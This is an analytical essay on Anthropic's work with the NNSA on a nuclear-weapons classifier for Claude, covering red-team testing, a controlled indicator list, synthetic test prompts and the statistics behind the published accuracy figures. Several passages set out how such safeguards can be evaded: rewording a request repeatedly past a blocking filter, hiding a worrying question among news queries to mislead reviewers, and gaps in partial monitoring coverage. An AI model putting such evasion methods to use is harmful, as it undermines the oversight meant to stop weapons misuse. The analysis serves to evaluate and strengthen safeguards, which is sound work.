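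The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, leaves the same doubt. Anthropic lists two bodies that tested the model before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. It does not list the NNSA. The two institutes' assessments covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, among other things, but the card does not break this down, and the 2024 memorandum had kept nuclear risk out of the American institute's remit.

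Anthropic's public statements give some indirect evidence about the results. The lower of its two weapons thresholds covers nuclear weapons, and the company concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from it. In September 2025 it wrote that its models were also "significantly far away" from the higher threshold, which concerns help to state programmes. Anthropic could hardly have made either statement honestly if the NNSA had reported serious nuclear help. However, all the evidence it gives for these conclusions comes from biology. From May 2025, outsiders could also infer little about nuclear risk from the lower threshold. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold in biology, so they would have been in place whatever the NNSA found.

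The biology sections are much more detailed. For the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would mean significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable. The result was 2.53 times, which the company considered too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic also reported that every participant's plan contained critical failures.

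Sceptics can question those figures because the groups were small and the scores varied a lot within them. They could also argue that the limit of 2.8 is too lenient or that a written plan proves little. Anthropic and the NNSA have published no equivalent figures for the nuclear tests. Outsiders do not know what tasks the testers set, how many people took part, whether a control group worked without the model, what the scores were, or what score would have caused alarm. Anthropic also does not say whether the NNSA uses the company's own baseline, the tools available in 2023.

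Secrecy explains some of this silence, but probably not all of it. Anthropic published the figure of 2.53, which doesn't help anyone grow a pathogen, even though it might have attracted people who wanted to misuse the model. The NNSA could in principle release the number of testers or describe its grading scale without revealing anything about weapons. But even in biology, Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, and it can't decide alone what to publish about nuclear tests.

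### Whether a clean result would mean anything

Khlaaf objects to the classified tests because she doubts that Claude ever learned any nuclear secrets. She argues that if the model's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, a clean result does not show that NNSA staff questioned it thoroughly, since it may have had nothing to reveal. She considers such a result inconclusive and therefore a poor basis for a safeguard.

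If a model lacks nuclear weapons data, failing to get anything useful from it does not show that the testers' questions were good. But the test was also meant to find out whether this particular model could help someone build a weapon. If experts try hard and get nothing useful, it probably can't, whether because it lacks the data or because it reasons poorly.

Trying hard is an important condition because commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. A clean result could reflect those refusals more than a lack of knowledge, and someone might later find a way past them. In its biological tests, Anthropic addresses this by using a version of the model with the safeguards removed when it has one. It does not say whether the NNSA received such a version. If the agency tested only the public version, its results would partly measure how often Claude refuses, and Khlaaf's complaint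 would be stronger than she makes it.

The laboratories could test the red teamers' questions by training a copy of a model on classified documents inside a secure environment, then checking whether the red teamers could draw the material out. If they failed, the questions would need more work. The 2024 memorandum's provision for fine-tuned models would have allowed something similar, although its stated aim was to bring out a model's best performance. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA has tried this.

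The objection also holds only if the tests found no problems, and neither side has said that. NNSA staff may have found that Claude 3 Sonnet revealed nothing of value or that it gave a few troubling answers. The decision to build a classifier fits both possibilities, because a company might want a filter to stop a present problem or to prepare for a later one.

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it described the work as "going beyond assessing risk to build the tools needed to monitor for it". This suggests that the early tests did not need to find a danger, because their main use was to prepare the testers and the safeguards for stronger models. That is a fair reason for starting early, but it does not settle whether the tests were thorough. Repeating them could provide some evidence. If testers put the same questions to several generations of Claude and the later models began to give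 worrying answers, that would show the questions can detect at least some risks. The NNSA may have such results by now, but outsiders cannot see them.

The objection matters most for the indicator list, which Anthropic describes as "informed by" the NNSA's red teaming. If the agency had based the list only on what Claude revealed, and Claude had little to reveal, the list would have been poor. But weapons specialists already knew which subjects are sensitive, and they could have written most of such a list before the first test.

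## How classified knowledge became a list a company could use

The NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators contains topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is moving towards weapons development. The weapons specialists probably found it easier to name the sensitive subjects than to describe them to readers without a clearance. According to Anthropic, the agency chose the indicators to separate such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote them at a classification level that let the company's staff read them. Neither the agency nor Anthropic has published the list or any entry from it.

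### From the list to a tested classifier

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, then had to find out whether it sorted conversations as the NNSA intended. The list alone did not guarantee this, because a conversation can mention a listed topic in passing, approach it through a novel or a history essay, or avoid the usual vocabulary.

The obvious way to check the classifier would have been to have weapons experts label real conversations with Claude, then compare their labels with the classifier's. But Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and the NNSA had to keep some of its experts' knowledge classified. Anthropic writes that working within both constraints was the most challenging part of the project, harder than the technical work.

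The two sides avoided the problem by using synthetic prompts, which are test messages written for an evaluation rather than taken from users. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total above 300 and cites a company spokesperson who said Anthropic generated them to protect privacy. This meant a few cleared people could guide the test, and uncleared staff could produce as much material as they needed.

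Each prompt had an expected label, harmful or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the labels and gave feedback. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two sides repeated the cycle. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, but Anthropic mentions only the testing.

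It is not clear how closely the NNSA looked. A weapons specialist may have read every prompt and decided independently whether it was worrying, or someone at the agency may have checked that a table of scores matched the labels Anthropic had proposed. FedScoop writes that the agency confirmed whether the classifier's evaluations were correct, which sounds more like the first.

The NNSA's experts judged only invented messages. When the classifier later flagged real conversations, Anthropic decided which were harmless. No public account describes the company asking the NNSA about a doubtful real conversation. Keeping users' messages from the government protected their privacy, but it also meant that the people best able to judge ambiguous conversations saw no real ones.

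| | NNSA and the laboratories | Anthropic's engineers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons knowledge | Held it | Never saw it | Never saw it |
| Red-team sessions in the secure environment | Ran them | Received high-level metrics and guidance | Never saw the findings |
| Indicator list | Wrote it | Read it | Knows only its purpose |
| Example prompts | Wrote them | Read them | Never saw them |
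| Synthetic prompts | Received the test results | Generated and ran them | Knows roughly how many there were, and the overall results |
| Users' conversations with Claude | Never saw them | Held them | Users see only their own |

The table is based on Anthropic's description and its spokespeople's remarks to reporters, so it gives the company's account of the exchange. Nobody has said whether Anthropic has employees with clearances who saw more than their colleagues did.

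### What "controlled but not classified" means

Gault (2025), in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, reports that the list is controlled but not classified. US law restricts some unclassified information, and the penalties and access rules depend on the category.

One such category is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as "certain unclassified Government information" about nuclear facilities, materials, weapons and components. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, it can include weapons design information that was once Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access limitations*, a person may see it only after an official grants access. Anyone who passes it to an unauthorised person, even through negligence, breaks the rules.

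A list of warning signs about weapons work might fit this category, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has publicly said which category applies. The list also resembles the Department of Energy's classification guides, which tell reviewers what facts about a weapon or project are secret. Some topics in the guides are not classified, but agencies must still limit them to people with a need to know. The NNSA may also have relied only on an agreement with the company. Under the rules for controlled nuclear information, each engineer would need an official's permission and a careless email could be an offence, whereas under a private agreement a leak might be only a breach of contract.

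The NNSA presumably had to have the list reviewed before sharing it. *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, from the Department of Energy contractor UCOR, explains that even unclassified information needs a review if classification guidance covers its subject. Only a trained reviewer, called a derivative classifier, can do the review. Until it is done, the department's rules require the author to protect the draft at the highest classification level it might contain. If no guidance covers a topic, the draft goes to the Director of Classification, who has up to 90 days to decide.

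The same requirement seems to apply to the NNSA's written feedback on each round of test results, since that was also new material on a classified subject. After the year of red teaming, the two sides had around half a year at most before Anthropic announced the classifier, so the reviewer may have been quick, or there may have been only a few rounds.

### What a shareable list leaves out

When a document mixes secret and public material, the department tells its authors to move the secret part into a classified addendum so that more people can read the rest. The indicator list is like the main text of such a document, shared without its addendum. It cannot include anything that is itself secret.

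Suppose a bakery sells a ginger biscuit that no competitor can copy, because the recipe includes a little ground bay leaf. The bakery hires an outside firm to answer its phones and wants the operators to note callers who seem to be reconstructing the recipe. If it tells them to listen for questions about bay leaf, it gives away the secret. If it lists only the ingredients competitors already know, such as ginger and treacle, the operators will miss a caller who asks about bay leaf. It could list "any question about spices", which covers bay leaf without naming it, but the operators will also note home cooks and people with allergies.

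For each secret, the NNSA had to either cover it with a broad entry and accept more false positives, or leave a gap.

The Department of Energy's public rules name subjects that it presumes to be Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the details of critical steps in making nuclear material. They also name subjects that it presumes to be unclassified, such as basic science, most of civilian nuclear power, and general descriptions of how production processes work. An engineer could have used these rules to build a crude filter without the NNSA's help. The NNSA's list must have been more specific than the rules but less specific than the secrets themselves. That level of detail made it useful to Anthropic and also worth controlling.

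The omissions probably matter less than they seem to for ordinary users, who don't know the secret either and so can't ask for it by name. They would have to ask many questions about related subjects, and the list probably covers many of those subjects. In the bakery example, a caller who has never thought of bay leaf will start by asking about spices.

The gap matters more when someone already suspects the answer and wants a single fact confirmed. That person is likely to be a specialist, perhaps in a state programme, and may ask a short, technical question that doesn't mention weapons. The list could also fail if Claude's answer included a sensitive detail that nobody had asked for. If the detail was too secret for the list, Anthropic's engineers would have no reason to think it sensitive.

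The synthetic prompts were a poor way to find such gaps, because Anthropic generated them from examples that also had to be shareable. The NNSA could look for the gaps by running the classifier in the secure environment on prompts its experts wrote without withholding anything, and then tell Anthropic only the overall result. This would be far more informative than another few hundred synthetic prompts, but no public account mentions such a test.

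A list also goes out of date. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA could in principle keep up, because the feedback cycle can continue for as long as both sides want. In 2026, however, the department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA still sends Anthropic updates.

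### What the list and its labels give away

In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that public facts can become secret in combination. The Department of Energy's rules cover two ways this can happen. In classification by association, combining two or more unclassified facts in a particular way produces a classified statement. In classification by compilation, a large number of similar unclassified items become sensitive because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness".

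Even if every detail on the NNSA's list of indicators is public, an adversary who got the list would know which details the agency worries about and where to start. The NNSA therefore can't keep improving its indicators by adding more harmless details, because at some point a reviewer would have to classify the whole list, even if no single entry is secret.

One protection is to mix sensitive items with ordinary ones. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) allows cleared employees to collect published articles on nuclear weapons, but not to restrict a collection to articles that contain classified information. In an example from the department's training slides (2014), an employee may send a colleague a link to a public web page as part of a batch headed "Articles of Interest", even if the page's third paragraph contains something classified. Sending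 the link with the note "Check out paragraph 3" breaks the rule. The bakery could likewise put bay leaf among eleven spices it doesn't use, though its operators would then note more innocent callers. Hiding the most sensitive entries in an indicator list this way also produces more false positives.

Labels raise a similar problem. The department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy or classification status of such information when it appears in public. Under the bulletin, any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the information or confirm its accuracy or status counts as a comment. According to the slides, saying that a published design would not work is a comment, even as a joke. EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, teaches the same rule and warns that a comment can make public information more credible.

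Selective silence can also reveal a secret, as with the test scores. In an example from the slides, an official is asked whether there are nuclear weapons in each of three countries and answers "No", "No" and "No comment". The department recommends giving the same answer to every question of that type.

The NNSA came close to this line when it confirmed that a prompt was concerning, but it did not necessarily cross it. The label only has to mean that the question belongs to weapons development, not that the idea behind it is right. If the experts label questions about dead ends and workable ideas the same way, an uncleared reader cannot tell which is which. If they had labeled only the questions about workable ideas, each label would have been a technical hint, and Anthropic would have received hundreds of them.

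Labelling by subject is therefore safer than labelling by correctness, but it makes the classifier less informative. The classifier can detect that someone is interested in building a weapon, but not whether they are making progress, which is what a weapons specialist would most want to know.

A correction reveals more than a confirmation. If Anthropic expected a prompt to count as benign and the NNSA replied that it was concerning, the engineers would learn that something ordinary-looking in it mattered. The bulletin leaves some room for such exchanges, since cleared employees may discuss a classified subject with an uncleared technical expert if they know that the specific information they are giving is unclassified. But if the NNSA had corrected most labels and refused to discuss a few, its refusals might have pointed to a secret, as in the example of the three countries. The NNSA has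 not explained publicly how it handled a prompt it could not discuss.

Users might also get hints about what is on the list if the classifier made Claude visibly treat some nuclear questions differently from similar ones. In August 2025 Anthropic described the classifier as monitoring a share of Claude traffic, and users learn very little from a flag that only the company sees. They would learn more from a refusal or a closed account, but a refusal is weak evidence about the list, since Claude's general training also leads it to refuse some questions.

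There is an upper limit to what anyone could learn this way. Call the secrets *S*, everything the NNSA sent to Anthropic *M*, public knowledge *P* and the classifier *C*. If *M* was the only route by which the secrets could affect the classifier, then a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

*I*(*S*; *C* | *P*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *P*).

Studying the classifier can't teach an outsider who already has all the public knowledge more about the secrets than Anthropic's engineers could have learned from the NNSA's list, example prompts and feedback. Reviewers presumably judged that material to be unclassified, so the amount they could have learned should be small, but reviewers rely on judgment and do not measure it.

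The inequality also explains why the omissions are hard to avoid. If the NNSA's messages contain nothing about a particular secret, they cannot help the classifier recognise it, and the agency can change that only by revealing more.

### Trusting the people who write the list

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told Gault that secrecy places a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into such a classifier. Outsiders cannot see the list, and most would not be qualified to judge it. The few who are qualified mostly work or have worked for the institutions that wrote it.

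Without access to secrets, outsiders could check whether the list is too broad but not whether it is too narrow. Anthropic could publish how often the classifier flags nuclear engineers, doctors or historians, and those people could say whether the flags were reasonable. But nobody outside the NNSA and the laboratories could tell if a subject were missing, because showing the gap would mean describing that subject.

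The Department of Energy's rules forbid officials to classify nuclear information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. People with access can challenge a classification without fear of retaliation, and members of the public can propose that the department declassify something. These protections may not help here, because they apply to classified information and the list is not classified. Someone who thought the NNSA had left out an important subject, or included a harmless one, would have no obvious way to challenge it.

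The same problem has since appeared on a larger scale. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that by early August 2026 the Trump administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release, but has kept it confidential. The government and the companies don't have to publish the results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has asked the White House to release the framework. The case for secrecy looks weaker for the framework than for the indicator list, since a testing standard need not contain anything about weapons design.

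Stephenson's point is right, but I don't think it is a strong argument against using the list. The public already relies on the same laboratories to judge whether the country's weapons are safe, and cannot check that work either. The point better supports asking people with security clearances, other than those who wrote the list, to review it, and publishing whatever they are allowed to say about its quality. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has mentioned such a review.

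### Sensitive data in private hands

Khlaaf also objects in Gault's article that such partnerships could give lightly regulated companies access to very sensitive government data. The NNSA seems to have taken care to prevent that here, since by Anthropic's account it passed on only material that uncleared staff could read.

The list is still worth protecting, because it would point a reader to the useful parts of the open literature, as the uncensored Nth Country bibliography would have done. Anthropic's copy is only as safe as the company's systems. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on two unnamed people. The report concerned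 the theft of models, but a company is unlikely to guard its internal documents better than its models, so it is at least a reason for concern.

Khlaaf's worry also depends on what a company does with the information. Anthropic could keep the list inside a small system that only assigns labels, where few people would see it. If the company instead included it in a general model's training data, users might be able to extract parts of it in conversation. Anthropic has not said whether it keeps the list and the example prompts out of Claude's training data. It could probably answer that without revealing anything sensitive.

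Other arrangements bring AI companies much closer to classified work. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an early 2025 agreement to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to OpenAI's models and to run one of them on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The work was to include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear weapons and materials, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review how the laboratories used the models. Those researchers have to follow the usual rules on access to classified information, but they could still see far more than a list of warning signs. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies more strongly to this agreement than to a document that the NNSA wrote for people without clearances.

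## How the nuclear classifier works and how well it was measured

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that 96% of the nuclear classifier's labels were correct. The test used a few hundred synthetic prompts, most of them concerning. Concerning conversations are presumably rare among real users, so the classifier's usefulness depends on error rates that a test of this size could not measure well.

### What the classifier reads and what follows a flag

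Anthropic says the classifier identifies concerning nuclear "queries" in real time, but elsewhere describes it as sorting conversations or "exchanges", which leaves unclear whether it checks Claude's replies. If it checks only the user's messages, it would miss a sensitive detail that Claude volunteers in reply to a harmless question. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's separate filters for biological weapons check both sides of the conversation, so the nuclear classifier may do so too.

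The classifier outputs a label. Anthropic also mentions "classifier scores", which suggests that the classifier scores each item and flags those above a cutoff, as most classifiers do. The published results cover only one cutoff, so they don't show how many extra false flags Anthropic would have to accept to catch the prompts the classifier missed.

After the classifier flags a conversation, a second system reviews it together with others, and Anthropic then decides whether it was harmful. The company has not described what it does after that for nuclear conversations. For an earlier system that monitored a different kind of misuse, staff read the flagged material and warned or banned users whose violations they confirmed. The nuclear procedure is probably similar.

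### Whether it blocks conversations

Several news reports said the classifier can block conversations. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave building nuclear reactors as an example of a concerning conversation it can block. That example is wrong, because the NNSA chose its indicators to let discussions of nuclear energy through. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* said the tool "detects and blocks" requests for weapons designs. However, Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, wrote that Anthropic was still developing a way to block them.

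Anthropic's own account doesn't support the reports that the classifier blocks replies. It calls the classifier an "experimental addition" to its safeguards that monitors a share of the conversations people have with Claude. Anthropic's shorter announcement describes it as part of a system for identifying misuse. Neither text mentions the classifier stopping a reply. Reporters may have inferred blocking from the phrase "in real-time", but a program can label a conversation immediately and only pass the label to reviewers. The evidence from August 2025 suggests that the classifier only monitored conversations. Claude would probably have refused a request for a bomb design anyway, as it usually does.

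Whether it blocks or monitors changes what its detection rate means. In Anthropic's test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and missed 5.2%. Suppose that someone rewords a forbidden request 20 times, and that each version has an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier. If the classifier blocks, the chance that at least one version gets through is

1 − 0.948²⁰ ≈ 66%.

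If the classifier silently monitors every conversation, the user escapes notice only if it misses all 20 versions, which is practically impossible. Real attempts are not independent, because wording that fools a classifier once will tend to fool it again, so the estimates for both blocking and monitoring are too extreme. Still, repeated attempts help a user get past a classifier that blocks requests, and they make detection more likely when it only monitors them. A blocked user also learns which wording to abandon.

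The weakness of monitoring is that the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews the conversation. In its Risk Report, Anthropic argues that a non-expert making a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to act. A nuclear project would take at least as long. The argument is much weaker for a specialist who wants only one fact confirmed.

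Partial coverage weakens the monitor further. Axios reported that Anthropic had started by monitoring a limited amount of traffic, and the company has not published the percentage. If it checked 10% of conversations at random, it would have about a 9.5% chance of flagging a given concerning one. Someone who had 30 such conversations would have about a 95% chance of being flagged at least once. If Anthropic instead selected 10% of users, it would never check the other 90%, no matter how many concerning conversations they had.

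For biological weapons, Anthropic relies on real-time filters that stop Claude from producing the information a weapon-maker would need. In May 2025 it also planned to monitor conversations afterwards, because a monitor has more time and computing power than a filter that must keep up with the user. By February 2026 it had given this lower priority because it had not found such monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". It does not appear to have said whether that judgement also applies to the nuclear monitor.

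### What the test figures imply

The test used the synthetic prompts, more than 300 by FedScoop's count, with labels the NNSA had checked. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios at first reported the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as benign conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected the story.

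These three percentages are enough to work out the mix of prompts. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, and the classifier made no mistakes on the benign ones, its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed. Those errors made up 3.8% of all the labels, so

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, and *p* ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning, or between 71% and 75% allowing for rounding. In a set of 300, about 219 would be concerning and 81 benign. The caption to Anthropic's chart of the results is consistent with the premise of this estimate. According to the caption, the classifier correctly assessed all the true negatives and almost 95% of the true positives.

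The classifier must have missed a whole number of prompts, so the percentages also narrow down the size of the test. A set of exactly 300 prompts can't produce them. The smallest set above 300 that can has 312 prompts, with 12 missed. Twelve misses fit any total from 312 to about 320, with roughly 230 concerning prompts and between 79 and 90 benign ones. The next possibility is 13 misses in a set of about 340. This assumes that the three percentages describe a single run on the whole set.

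The 96% accuracy figure depends on the share of benign prompts in the test. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73%. If half the prompts had been benign, the same classifier with the same error rates would have scored 97.4%.

The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but this result rests on the smallest number of cases. If it wrongly flagged a share *f* of all benign nuclear prompts, the chance of it flagging none of 81 would be (1 − *f*)⁸¹. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.6%, so by the usual statistical standard the test could rule out only rates above about 3.6%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign prompt in 100 would have had a 44% chance of the same result.

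The estimate of the detection rate is more precise because the test included a larger number of concerning prompts. If the classifier caught 219 of 231, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 91% to 97%.

Both calculations treat the prompts as independent and typical of what users write, but there are reasons to doubt this. The prompts were developed from the NNSA's examples, so many may be variations on the same few ideas. If the benign prompts came from only ten distinct examples, and the classifier treated all the variations on an example alike, the test would amount to ten cases, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 26%. The number of examples the NNSA supplied is not public.

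Anthropic also tested in repeated rounds. If the engineers reused the same prompts each time, the final score partly reflects how well they had fitted the classifier to those prompts. Using fresh prompts in the last round would have avoided this, but Anthropic's description is unclear about whether it did so. The company fairly calls the testing preliminary.

### What happens when dangerous conversations are rare

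When few conversations are concerning, most of a filter's flags can be wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real rates for nuclear conversations, but suppose that one in 10,000 conversations is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 benign ones. About 9% of its flags would be right.

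That example may be too harsh on the classifier, because it applies the error rate to every benign conversation, including those about recipes or tax returns, which a nuclear classifier would hardly ever flag. Anthropic's test presumably measured errors on benign nuclear topics, such as education, medicine and research, and Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. Suppose instead that 5,000 of the million conversations are about nuclear matters, that 100 of these are concerning, and that the classifier makes mistakes only among the remaining 4,900.

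| Share of benign items wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, if errors occur across all traffic | Flags that are right, if errors occur only in nuclear conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (the most the test allows) | 0.3% | 35% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 95% |

The test results are consistent with every row, so the classifier's flags could be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Anthropic's choice of a narrow subject helps a great deal, because it keeps most benign conversations well away from the cutoff. How common concerning conversations are matters just as much. If only one in a million were concerning, a 0.1% error rate among nuclear conversations would produce about five wrong flags for each right one.

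Whether a low share of correct flags is a problem depends on what Anthropic does with them. If the classifier blocked conversations, each wrong flag would deny someone, such as a student or a doctor, an answer. If it only monitors them, a wrong flag mostly takes up reviewing time, though the user also loses some privacy if a person reads the conversation. A monitor can therefore accept more wrong flags in order to miss less. The published result, with no wrong flags and about one concerning prompt in 20 missed, looks better suited to a blocker. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the option of blocking, or it may have found no cutoff that caught more without many more wrong flags.

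Most wrongly flagged conversations would come from professionals such as nuclear engineers, who discuss sensitive subjects every day. In biology, Anthropic handles this problem by vetting some customers and exempting them from its filters. One large life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Exemptions are less urgent for the nuclear classifier while it only monitors conversations, but Anthropic would probably need something similar if the classifier began blocking them.

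### Hierarchical summarization

Anthropic's second review step, hierarchical summarization, predates the nuclear classifier. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in February 2025, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, as a way to monitor Claude's "computer use" feature, which lets the model operate a computer for a user. A classifier that looks at one request at a time cannot distinguish someone clicking a button to test a website from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

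The method first uses a language model to condense each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and whether anything happened in the real world. Hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can then write a report on the overall pattern, usually for one user. The report sorts the activity into levels of harm and cites particular interactions. If it suggests a violation, a human reviewer reads the original text of the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

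Anthropic's own staff compared summaries of single interactions with the original text. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Those results concern computer use. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second-stage reports are harder to score because they contain broader inferences about what a user is doing.

Outside evidence is mixed at best. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models as monitors of AI agents that operate computers, using methods that included hierarchical summarization, and found such monitoring difficult. But these agents take many small actions in sequence, and a written conversation about nuclear weapons is probably easier to judge.

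For nuclear conversations, Anthropic uses the step to review several flagged conversations together. In the earlier example of 95 right flags and 1,000 wrong ones, suppose this second step clears 99% of the wrong flags but also mistakenly clears 10% of the right ones. About 85 right flags and 10 wrong ones would remain. The share of flags that are right would rise from 9% to about 90%, while detection would fall from 95% to 85%. Anthropic has not published the actual rate at which the step clears either kind of flag.

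Anthropic does run a similar chain elsewhere. Its February 2026 report describes a monitor that looks for harmful actions by Claude when the company's own staff use the model for programming. The monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week. Another classifier removes the common kinds of false positive, and a summarising tool condenses what is left. One researcher then reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Staff could not read every flag, so the quality of the review depends almost entirely on how well the intermediate steps discard the right ones.

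Reviewing flagged conversations also cannot find those the classifier missed. For computer use, Anthropic summarised traffic directly, and the summaries revealed attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the summariser had not been told to look for. In February 2025 Sumers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to help specialists study patterns of use. The method might catch some of the classifier's misses if it also runs on unflagged nuclear conversations, but Anthropic mentions only flagged ones in its account of the nuclear system.

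Context can also mislead reviewers, because a user who asks one worrying question among many about the news may look like someone following current events. A user who knows how the review works could do this deliberately.

### What happened with real users

Anthropic reported two observations from the first deployment. Both are anecdotes without numbers, but they are informative in different ways.

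During what Anthropic calls "recent events in the Middle East", the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic does not name the events, though Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. Hierarchical summarization, the second step, correctly identified the conversations as harmless. This is good evidence that the step can work, at least for a large and recognisable group of innocent conversations.

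The false positives on news discussion are also a reason not to read much into the perfect score on benign prompts. Anthropic had taken that score to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the synthetic prompts evidently did not represent news discussion well. A news event can also make thousands of people ask about enrichment or warheads in the same week, so a false-positive rate measured in a quiet month could be far too low for a crisis. Reviewers would then have the most false positives to clear at a time when a real attempt might be easier to hide.

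The classifier also flagged queries from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This was in effect a blind test, and the prompts were probably less influenced by the NNSA's examples than the synthetic ones were. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any. The red teamers were also trying to get past Claude's refusals, and had no reason to disguise their subject from the classifier.

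TechRadar wrote that Anthropic claimed to be catching real-world misuse attempts already, but the only example Anthropic gives involves its own staff. Anthropic says the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, which the company found more complex and surprising than the synthetic data, but it gives no rate to support this.

Anthropic could fairly easily measure one of the missing rates, the share of flagged conversations that deserved the flag, because its reviewers already examine them. Publishing that share would reveal nothing about the indicators. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because someone would have to find the concerning conversations that the classifier did not flag. In the assumed example, the classifier misses about five in each million conversations, so a reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would find one in roughly 190,000. Sumers and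 colleagues also point out that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns.

Planting test prompts in live traffic, as the red teamers did by accident, would avoid both problems. Anthropic could repeat this with a known number of prompts, and NNSA specialists could write some of them without telling the engineers what to expect.

### How Anthropic tests its other filters

The company has already put its biological filters through more demanding tests. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the filters on many questions. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and receive eight harmful biological questions that the filters would normally block. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part. They look for the filters' weakest point, whereas the nuclear classifier's 94.8% detection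 rate is an average over prompts that were not written to evade it.

A nuclear version of this contest would be difficult to run because the questions would have to be safe to share with strangers, and someone with a clearance would have to judge whether an answer was informative. An easier contest would have hackers try to discuss an agreed harmless stand-in topic without triggering a flag. That would test the classifier's method but not the indicator list.

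Anthropic has also published more about the monitor for its staff's programming work than about the nuclear classifier. According to its February report, the monitor detected 91% of 187 synthetic examples, all 37 test cases from the British government's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 cases from another outside group. The samples are small, and the company calls the evaluation an early pilot. Anthropic could publish the same kinds of detail about the nuclear classifier, including sample sizes and who supplied the test cases, without endangering nuclear secrets.

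A filter also has to run on the traffic that matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Coverage is even more of a concern for the nuclear monitor, which at first ran on only a share of Claude's traffic.

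The August 2025 figures appear to remain the only public measurements of the nuclear classifier. Anthropic's 2026 reports offer little help in judging its performance since then, because their weapons categories cover chemical and biological weapons. The February risk report has four categories of catastrophic risk, two of them on chemical and biological weapons. The August report has three, one of them on chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The weapons thresholds in the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also cover chemical and biological weapons.

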